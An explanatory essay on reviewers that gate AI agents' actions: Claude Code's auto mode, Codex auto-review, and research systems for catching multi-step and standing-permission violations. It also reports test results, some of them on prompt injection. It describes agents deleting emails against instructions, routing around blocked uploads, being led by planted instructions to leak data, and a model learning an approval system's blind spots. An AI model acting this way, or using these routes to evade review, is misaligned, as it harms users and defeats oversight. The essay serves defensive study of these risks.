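A case from February 2026 shows what can happen without such a safeguard. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. By her own public account, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation outgrew the model's context, the text it can take in at once. The software condensed the earlier part to make room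 and lost her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue had withheld authorisation about as clearly as anyone could. But her instruction was only text in the agent's context, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If the email tool had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even if her instruction had dropped out of its context. A separate reviewer would also have helped, but only if it had read her original message and not the condensed version.

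### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode leaves the decision to its classifier. The original version, which Anthropic described in March 2026, handles each action in up to three steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, run immediately. Actions that match the user's narrow allow rules also run. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as those that allow any shell command or any Python script, because the classifier would otherwise never see the commands that can do the most damage.
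2. Edits to files inside the project run without the classifier, because the developer can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations outside the project. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

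The first two steps ignore authorisation because the actions seem harmless or easy to undo. The second step can still cause losses, because version control protects only committed work. An agent can destroy a developer's uncommitted changes in the project by overwriting them, without the classifier checking the edit.

The classifier works through a fixed sequence. It checks the action against block rules, then against exceptions, and then considers what the user intended. Anthropic supplies more than twenty block rules in four groups:

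- Destroying or leaking data, for example by force-pushing, which overwrites a project's history on the server, or by sending internal data outside the company.
- Weakening security, for example by disabling logs, installing keys that give lasting access or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an outside repository or sending data to a service that the user never named.
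- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by deploying to production or changing a job that the agent didn't create.

Some of these rules concern ownership more than damage. Cancelling a colleague's job may waste only an hour of computing, but the user has no right to authorise it. The exceptions cover routine cases that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Companies can edit the rules, the exceptions and the list of systems that the classifier treats as trusted, which by default contains only the current repository.

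In the last step, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The classifier also has to judge what an action will do, so it evaluates the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs, and it treats several commands joined together as one action.

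#### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removed the tool output mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the action without access to that instruction, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

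When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. This is direct evidence that authorisation matters, because without the user's words the classifier could still recognise danger but couldn't tell which dangerous actions the user wanted.

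The restriction causes problems with requests like "cancel my job". The classifier isn't shown the list of jobs that the cluster returned, so if the user never named a particular job, it can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in that list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because the restriction gives better protection against planted instructions. Anthropic later gave the classifier some facts, such as a repository's visibility, which partly make up for the missing information.

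When an agent delegates a task to a second agent, the second agent receives it as though it came from the user. If the first agent decided on its own to delete old branches, the deletion would then look fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. It also reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results, but it can only add a warning then because the actions have already happened.

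#### What follows a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The session continues, so a wrong refusal usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, auto mode ends the process.

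This treats every refusal as something the agent should solve, but only the user can settle some of them. For example, the agent can't find out by retrying which branches the user considers old.

### What auto mode missed

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. Anthropic used it to measure the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks. The second contained 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

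| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Without the second stage, auto mode would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 calls instead of about 40. But the second stage let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, compared with one in 25 of the leaks.

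In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed changes awaiting review. The classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which the user had never mentioned. In another, it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission.

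Like the agent, the classifier mistook consent to a goal for consent to the means. It did better on leaks, perhaps because few requests could be mistaken for permission to send passwords to a stranger. The leaks were also synthetic, while the overeager actions were real, so the comparison only suggests this explanation. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

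The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This sample wasn't random, because someone had to notice each action before it could be included. Overeager actions that nobody objected to would be missing, and they may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but may be worse for people who read every request carefully. It doesn't recommend the mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

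### How Codex rates risk and authorisation

By default, the sandbox around OpenAI's Codex lets the agent read files, edit the project folder and run local commands without network access. If the agent asks to go beyond these limits, the user can leave the decision to a reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but gives Codex no additional permissions.

According to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), a guide published outside OpenAI, the reviewer rates a request's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and the user's authorisation as unknown, low, medium or high. Authorisation hardly matters for a low- or medium-risk action, decides whether a high-risk one is approved if no rule forbids it, and can't get a critical one approved. OpenAI's summary of the rules doesn't define "enough" authorisation. OpenAI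 publishes the full policy with Codex's source code, and companies can replace part of it with their own.

The reviewer's first version didn't rate authorisation separately. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced it, describes a single risk score, with automatic approval only below 80. A single score can't show whether a request failed because the action was too destructive or because nobody had asked for it. Asking the user may be enough if the agent wants to delete a folder they never mentioned, but the agent should look for another way if the deletion would wipe a company's backups.

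#### More context than auto mode

Codex's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier. It normally receives the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, the relevant tool calls and their output, and the proposed action. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

In the "cancel my job" case, such a reviewer could see whether the job list showed the user as the owner. But it could also read any instructions planted in that list, and any update in which the agent wrongly claimed to have checked. Anthropic found that this kind of context made its classifier worse, but nobody has published a test of the two designs on the same actions.

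After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews in the same turn. If the reviewer runs out of time, the action doesn't run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

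A user can override a denial by picking one recently denied action and approving it for one retry in the same context. The reviewer sees that approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. When people approve requests by hand, they can also approve a whole type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI. This saves time, but it recreates the problem that auto mode had with earlier approvals, since the next action of the same type may do far more damage.

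#### From 10,000 actions to seven refusals

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how this worked inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The paper notes that these ratios depend on the use and on the sandbox settings.

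With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests, so the reviewer cut interruptions by a factor of 240. That figure measures convenience, and the snapshot doesn't show whether all 713 approved actions were harmless or whether the seven denied ones were dangerous.

Trębacz and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved internal requests from March 2026. The other 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and users tired of prompts sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

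The researchers measured misses with synthetic cases because ordinary use at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager cases, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The researchers don't say how many of these cases they tested. The reviewer also denied 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run remote code, leak secrets or upload data. The share it denied fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it didn't consider them serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, so some of the measured misses reflect disagreement about severity.

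The researchers also list the reviewer's limits. Their own attackers misled it into approving some commands. It never sees actions inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its intentions could phrase a dangerous request to look harmless. The researchers conclude that the reviewer shouldn't be treated as a security guarantee.

### Why the two firms' figures can't be compared

Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems review different actions, and the companies tested them on different cases, so we can't conclude from Anthropic's 17% and OpenAI's 9.7% that Codex's reviewer misses fewer overeager actions.

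| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Everything except safe tools, narrow allow rules and edits inside the project | Only requests that already need approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, at low reasoning effort |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
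| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The test cases are the biggest obstacle. Anthropic's 52 cases are real agent actions that a person objected to, and they include partial permissions, such as a request to clean up a pull request. A synthetic case has only the ambiguity its designer put in, and designers may write clearer violations than agents commit. OpenAI's set could also be harder in some respects, but nobody outside the company can tell without seeing the cases. Anthropic's small sample adds doubt, since 9.7% falls just inside the plausible range for auto mode's miss rate.

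The false alarm rates have different denominators. A test command that needs no network access runs inside Codex's sandbox without reaching the reviewer, while auto mode may have to send the same command to its classifier. OpenAI's 0.9% therefore applies to a small, riskier group of requests. The seven denials are 0.07% of all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, but they include correct denials as well as false alarms.

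A miss can also have different consequences in each product. If auto mode wrongly allows a shell command, the command runs with whatever access Claude Code has. If Codex's reviewer wrongly approves a request, the command gains access that the sandbox would have denied. However, thousands of other commands never left the sandbox and so couldn't have reached the network. A fair comparison would run both reviewers on the same logged actions, with the same people deciding which ones the user had authorised.

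### A third verdict

Both products let their reviewer either allow or deny an action. Neither choice is quite right for "clean up old branches", because the user wants some branches deleted and the best response is to ask which ones. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between running an action, asking the user and refusing the action.

They define 14 patterns that determine the verdict. Four lead to running the action, including a plain lookup, a single limited change, and a change whose target an earlier step has already settled. Five lead to a question:

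- A safety-critical detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- The user's authority is unclear, for instance because someone else supposedly approved the action.
- The action is irreversible and has a large impact, even if the user seems to have authorised it.
- The target is ambiguous, such as one of two files with the same name.
- The action depends on something nobody has checked, such as closing a ticket that the agent presumes someone has resolved.

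The remaining five lead to refusal whatever the user wants. They cover leaking data, destroying audit evidence, stealing credentials, harming a particular person and disabling a service. The request "Cancel my job" would probably count as having an ambiguous target, so the agent would ask which job to cancel and then proceed.

#### Training data and threshold

To make the training data, Chen and colleagues set up nine working business applications, including a code host, a team chat, a ticketing system and a health records system, and filled them with invented data. An AI agent carried out tasks in them without any safety check. The researchers turned each tool call into a record that contained the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed action, but not its result. Two language models labelled each record independently, and the researchers settled disagreements. They also checked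 the whole test set, where human agreement with the labels was 92%. Adding records adapted from five existing benchmarks brought the total to 9,203, of which they used 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing.

The model produces a probability for each verdict. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two:

q = P(run) / (P(run) + P(ask))

The reviewer runs the action if q reaches a threshold that the company sets, and asks the user if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives 0.55 to running an action, 0.25 to asking and 0.20 to refusing. Then q is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.25), or about 0.69. The main test used a threshold of 0.68, so the action would run. The threshold that best balanced unnecessary and missing questions varied among the nine applications. It was 0.78 for the password manager, where the model would ask, and 0.38 for the ticketing system. A company can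 therefore make the reviewer more cautious by raising the threshold, without retraining the model, but it can't use the threshold to turn a refusal into permission.

#### Scores

The table shows the results for Safety Sentry and four of the 18 models that the researchers compared it with. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Refused when it should have | Asked when it should have run the action | Ran the action when it should have asked |
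|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 92.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 3.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the model before training | 52.0 | 56.1 | 23.0 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 asked the fewest unnecessary questions, but it ran more than half of the actions it should have asked about. Safety Sentry kept both error rates near 5%. The researchers chose its threshold using the test results, which could have inflated its measured accuracy, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave almost the same accuracy, 91.1%.

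Safety Sentry's lead over the larger models is less impressive because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same 14 patterns, while the other models received only instructions. Part of its lead comes from familiarity with one view of when to ask. Reasonable people could disagree with that view, for example about whether an agent should ask before taking a single irreversible action that the user has already requested. The scores also measure agreement with the labels, not how much harm the verdicts would prevent.

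A test on an email service kept out of training is more informative. Safety Sentry gave the right verdict on 85.4% of 198 records, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a difference of nine records. It also stopped to ask about 16.5% of the actions it should have run, up from 5.1% on the services used in training. A company installing it for a new application should expect more interruptions than the main results suggest.

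#### Standing permission

Some authorisation predates the current task. A manager may have told the agent months ago that it can always issue small refunds, or that it must never delete anything without asking. Chen and colleagues added notes like these to some records, so that the correct verdict on the same action depended on the user. Some notes were attacks that claimed permission for actions the reviewer should never approve.

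The larger models handled these notes poorly. In pairs of records that differed only in the note, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 69.6% to 52.2%. Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%. Safety Sentry learned to handle such notes from its training data. Removing them from that data lowered its accuracy on all test records with notes from 87.5% to 74.3%, but hardly changed its accuracy on the other records.

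The notes in that test were short and stated their conditions clearly, but real ones go out of date. In a further test on 100 examples, the researchers added contradictory or superseded permissions. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81%, and the share of actions that the model ran when it should have asked rose from 5.7% to 12%. The online shop's agent could easily have such notes. Suppose its manager allowed refunds of up to $500 in March and lowered the limit to $100 in June. If the record keeps both notes without their dates, a reviewer can't tell whether a $300 refund still has her permission.

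## Harm spread over several steps, and misleading context

A reviewer with an up-to-date record of what the user has authorised can still approve something the user has forbidden, because the evidence may lie in the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. While working, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

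Sorting one action at a time does not reveal the problem here. The agent had to read the invoices to reconcile them, and writing a file in its own workspace is a low-tier step. The email belongs in a higher tier, but its reviewer will see a permitted tool, a recipient the user named and an ordinary file name. If she approves it, the auditor receives the rows the user wanted to keep private.

In a cumulative violation, the user permits each step, but the steps together do what the user forbade. Hossain and colleagues contrast this with a local violation, which is evident from the proposed call alone, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

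In the invoice case, a reviewer who opened the attachment would see the problem, since raw rows don't look like totals. But a file's contents don't always show what went wrong. If the user had told the agent to leave out one supplier, a total that wrongly included that supplier would look like any other total. The reviewer would need to know which rows the agent had added up.

Several steps can add up to a violation even when no agent is misbehaving. *Local Allow, Global Deny (2026)* studies agents that look harmless and work towards a legitimate purpose. In its running example, the user does not authorise the agent to let its disclosures depend on why a calendar slot is busy, such as a confidential interview. An agent allowed to read the calendar and write to outsiders could reveal the reason without breaking either permission. Different agents can also carry out the steps. *OpenAgentFlow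 (2026)*, a system for setting safety limits across many agents, describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and a later one writing related values elsewhere, such as a contact's phone number in calendar notes.

Huang blames the Replit deletion partly on a long series of unchallenged operations, and imagines an approval record that shows 47 approved steps but not what they lead to.

### Tracking what a file was made from

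Hossain and colleagues built a system for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL). A recorder logs every call the agent makes, with its actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of its work. From this log, a monitor keeps a graph of which files the agent derived from which others, where it copied them and to whom it gave access. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it:

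ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)

In the invoice case, the log contains one event in which the agent selects the raw rows and another in which it writes report.csv, so the file's ancestry includes the raw rows. When the agent asks to send the file, the monitor works out the combined effect, which is that a file built from raw rows would go to the auditor. It compares that effect with the user's instruction and gives one of three verdicts:

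- **Unknown**, if the record of the file's history is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the combined effect breaks the user's instruction.
- **Allowed**, in every other case.

The monitor checks for gaps first, so it never treats missing evidence as proof of safety.

Tracing the outgoing file back to the raw rows would not be enough, because correct totals come from those rows too. The monitor also has to consider how the agent produced the file, for example whether it summed the rows or copied them. This works only when the recorder captures that step and the user's instruction is clear enough to compare with it. Hossain and colleagues offer no guarantee for unfamiliar tools, side effects that nobody observes or ambiguous instructions.

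### Four ways to show a reviewer the same request

A person can also review the ledger's evidence on an approval screen. The screen quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and describes the combined effect in a sentence or two above the buttons. In the invoice case, the description says that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind the description. The reviewer must still judge whether the request is a violation, because the screen doesn't label it as one.

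Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others, assigning 20 volunteers to each. Each of the 80 volunteers decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
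|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | All of that, the user's instructions and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| CCL | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

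With the ledger, the share of harmful requests that people approved fell from 55% (66 of 120) to 24.2% (29 of 120). Most of the drop, 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points, came from giving reviewers more facts, which a plain log also does. The ledger itself accounts for the rest, from 32.5% to 24.2%, and that effect is uncertain. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, the estimated effect was a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger might therefore prevent many more mistakes than a log does, or no more than a log does.

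Reviewers with the ledger decided about five seconds faster than those with the log and answered more comprehension questions correctly, 81.7% compared with 76.7%, although the interval for the comprehension difference included zero. They approved two fewer harmless requests out of 120. The ledger gave no advantage when a violation depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. A one-sentence summary may be too short to show how one file became another and then a third.

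The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The researchers did not publish an analysis plan before collecting the data, and they call the results exploratory. Half of the requests were harmful, so the study provides little evidence about how carefully people would check when almost every request is harmless.

Reviewers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although it showed them the combined effect. They approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations and 7 of 40 local ones, so harm spread over several steps remained harder to recognise than local harm, even with the ledger.

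### How well the monitor finds violations

The study with people used consequence statements that were assumed to be correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitor on 120 moments when an agent was about to break the user's instructions and 120 matching harmless ones. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also flagged five of the harmless cases and returned "unknown" for two.

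The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. All the figures below come from the 80 cumulative violations in the test.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 (86.2%) |
| Without the record of what each file came from | 48 (60.0%) |
| Without comparison to the user's instructions | 30 (37.5%) |
| Without any memory of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) |
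| Complete, with part of the log missing | 51 (63.8%) |
| Complete, against attacks designed with the monitor in mind | 60 (75.0%) |

The version without memory comes closest to a scheme that sorts actions one at a time, and it missed four out of five. Removing the user's instructions also raised false alarms from 5 to 15 of 120 harmless cases. A general warning about sensitive data therefore can't replace knowing what this user said about that data.

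The monitor reduced harm when used as a gate that blocks both violations and unknowns. An agent running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carried out the forbidden effect in 52 of 120 attacked runs without the gate and in 6 with it. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. The check added a median of 24 milliseconds and required no extra language model calls.

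These results depend on a complete log. When part of it was missing, blocking every unknown cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing, but they have not tested this. The test set is also small, with 24 attack templates that the researchers ran repeatedly, and both agents used small models. A large company's file systems and messaging tools could produce many more gaps and ways to combine steps.

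### What banks do about split deposits

Banks faced a version of this problem with people. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so someone who wants to avoid the report may split the money into smaller deposits. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, gives the example of John, who has $15,000 in cash from selling his truck. If he deposits $7,500 at one branch in the morning and $7,500 at another in the afternoon, a teller who looks at only one deposit will see nothing to report.

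The legal answer is to add the deposits together. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 paid in or taken out during one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as the same bank, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day. The rule doesn't depend on John's motives, so a computer can apply it.

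But if John deposits $7,500 on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, no day's total exceeds the limit. A 1986 law bans structuring, which means splitting deposits like this to evade the report. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), deposits of $9,900 on different days, made to avoid a report, count as structuring even though the bank doesn't have to add them up. FinCEN's leaflet gives the penalty as up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

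A ban based on purpose, such as the ban on structuring, is harder to apply than a rule that adds up amounts. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, warns against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring. The bank should first look at the account's history and the nature of the transactions.

Investigations by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) show what can happen when investigators rely on the pattern of transactions. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an announcement from the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA), covers 278 structuring investigations in which auditors could tell where the money came from. In 91% of them, the owners had obtained it legally. In most cases, investigators had used the pattern to justify a seizure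 before asking the owners for an explanation. In 54 cases the owners gave a reasonable explanation, and the auditors mostly found no sign that anyone had looked into it. The ban on structuring also covers legally earned money, so 91% isn't a false alarm rate. But the IRS had meant the programme to disrupt criminal enterprises, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

Adding up amounts also produces a lot of reports. US banks filed about 21.5 million of the cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers that the law firm Orrick (2026) describes. The letter also cites a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the reports. The $10,000 threshold was once high, but it has not changed in more than 50 years and now catches ordinary business. A company that sets a limit for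 its agents would also have to revise it over time.

### Adding up an agent's actions

The online shop from the earlier examples lets its agent issue a $40 refund with only a log but requires review for a $4,000 one. A hundred $40 refunds also cost $4,000, and the agent could issue them in a few minutes without triggering a review. The same problem arises with reading data. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems (2026)* describes an agent that lists a whole set of records through many small queries, each of which it may be authorised to make.

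To add up the refunds, the shop needs a time window, an owner for the total and a unit in which to count.

**The window** sets how far back the total goes. If the shop counts refunds per session, the total resets with each new session. If it counts per day, someone like John can stay under the limit by waiting until the next day. A month-long window would catch both, but the agent's ordinary refunds might use up the limit by the end of the month. The shop could combine a short window with a low limit and a long window with a higher one. It could also check any steady run of refunds just under the review threshold, without assuming fraud.

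**The owner** of a total is whoever's actions count towards it. FinCEN considered this in *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling about a money-transfer company. On the same day, a customer gave cash to one of the company's representatives and $7,000 to another, for the same recipient. Neither representative knew of the other transaction, but the company knew of both. The reporting duty depends on what the institution knows, so the company has to add the transactions up. Similarly, a reviewer attached to one agent doesn't know what the other agents have done. If the shop runs ten agents, it has to add their refunds into one total that all the reviewers check.

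*The Irreversibility Budget (2026)* proposes such an account for irreversible effects. The system keeps a running total for each principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act, and adds each effect to it before the effect takes place. It blocks any effect that would take the agents' combined total over the limit. In the paper's tests, reviewers that judged actions separately approved every action, and the total went over the limit by as much as 48 times. With the budget, every run stayed within the limit as long as the system had counted each effect correctly. A bank can file its report after the deposit, but this system has to update the total beforehand because it can't recall emails an agent has already sent.

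The hardest part of adding up harm across steps is choosing a unit. Refunds are all in dollars, but nobody has a way to convert a deleted file and an email containing a customer's address into a common unit. Adding severity scores doesn't solve this, because the scores are only ranks, as in FMEA. *RATION (2026)* mostly uses counts instead. For each task, it limits, for example, the number of calls that write data or execute code, based on how similar tasks ran in the past. It combines these limits with any in the user's request, such as a spending limit or a permitted recipient. A program with fixed rules then keeps the totals as the agent works.

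Counts are easy to keep, but they treat all writes alike. An agent that corrects fifty typing errors uses up more of a limit on the number of writes than one that overwrites the price list once. *The Irreversibility Budget* leaves open how much each effect should count, including effects that depend on one another. Until someone solves this, a company can keep separate totals for money, records read, messages sent and items deleted. Limits on these totals catch repetition of one kind of action but not a mixture that stays under every limit.

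A limit on totals would not have caught the invoice case. The agent sent one file to one approved person, and a limit low enough to stop that would also stop the correct report. The email is forbidden because of its connection to an earlier step, so catching it requires a record of where the file came from, whereas a hundred refunds have to be added up. A scheme needs both checks, because neither catches both kinds of violation.

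### When to step in

When harm is spread over several steps, a reviewer also has to decide which step to stop. In the invoice case, it could object when the agent copies the raw rows or wait until the agent tries to send the file. Copying the rows might be a normal part of the work, so blocking it could stop harmless tasks. But sending the file is the last point at which anyone can prevent the leak, so a reviewer that waits until then has only one chance to catch it.

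Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Code, describes a general trade-off in building reviewers of agents' actions. A reviewer that steps in when an agent introduces a risky change blocks too much, but one that focuses on the few steps that execute or publish something has fewer opportunities to block.

A reviewer has several chances to stop an attack that needs several visible steps, and one of OpenAI's test results reflects this advantage. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded attacks, Trębacz and colleagues counted a success if Codex's reviewer would have denied any action in the run. It succeeded in 96.1% of cases. But this measure doesn't show whether the denied action came before the harmful one, because denying only the final clean-up step after a leak would also count.

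### Context that makes an action look milder

A reviewer that remembers earlier steps still needs accurate information. Information about the environment can be wrong by accident, as when a tool is mislabelled or a production database looks like a test copy. Text the agent has read, the agent's account of an action and its drive to finish the task can also mislead the reviewer.

Prompt injection usually arrives through text. In the invoice example, the vendor's note changed what the agent did, and the reviewer never saw the note. Anthropic hides such text from its classifier, while OpenAI shows tool output to its reviewer. Apollo Research points out that giving a reviewer more to read also increases cost and delay.

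An agent can tell a reviewer what it was trying to do, but its account of an action is also the one most likely to repeat its mistake. If the agent believes that report.csv contains totals, it will describe the file that way. CCL avoids this by taking the tool, file and recipient from its recorder. It also checks again if the arguments change after the reviewer has approved them. A summary from the monitor can mislead too. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make reviewers stop checking, and say a further study should show people faulty summaries to find out whether they notice.

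The third source of distortion is the agent's task. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent optimised to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". This is their main reason for giving the decision to a separate model, which has only to judge the action. In an example from inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude next tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's reviewer denied the action and asked the user what to do. Claude apparently chose the public site because it was an available place to put the file, not to leak the report.

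OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a more serious version of this problem. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not covered. In one, each step could look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI concluded that a model working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to achieve its goals. It paused access to the model, then turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. OpenAI now recommends asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed.

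To show that John broke the law on structuring, the government has to prove that he split his deposits to evade the report. A company that supervises an agent can stop a run without proving a purpose, because stopping a program that turns out to be harmless wastes some time but doesn't take anyone's property.

### What adversarial tests found

Several groups have tried to get dangerous actions past the two companies' reviewers. Their results give some idea of how effective misleading context can be, though each group used different attacks.

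In Apollo Research's two-week test of auto mode, the classifier missed 12% of the synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. These rates combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. The gain on the withheld attacks is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks, because Anthropic worked on the shared ones and the gain there could be partly specific to them. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

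Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to measure prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks that could have led to leaked data, fraud or stolen passwords.

| Agent | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
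| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | No permission checks | 19.03% |

The zero is weaker evidence about auto mode than it appears. The Claude models resisted all but about one attack in 1,100 without a reviewer, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%, although GPT-5.6 Sol started from a much higher rate. Ten runs of one scenario are also closer to one test repeated than to ten separate tests, so the 720 attempts are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

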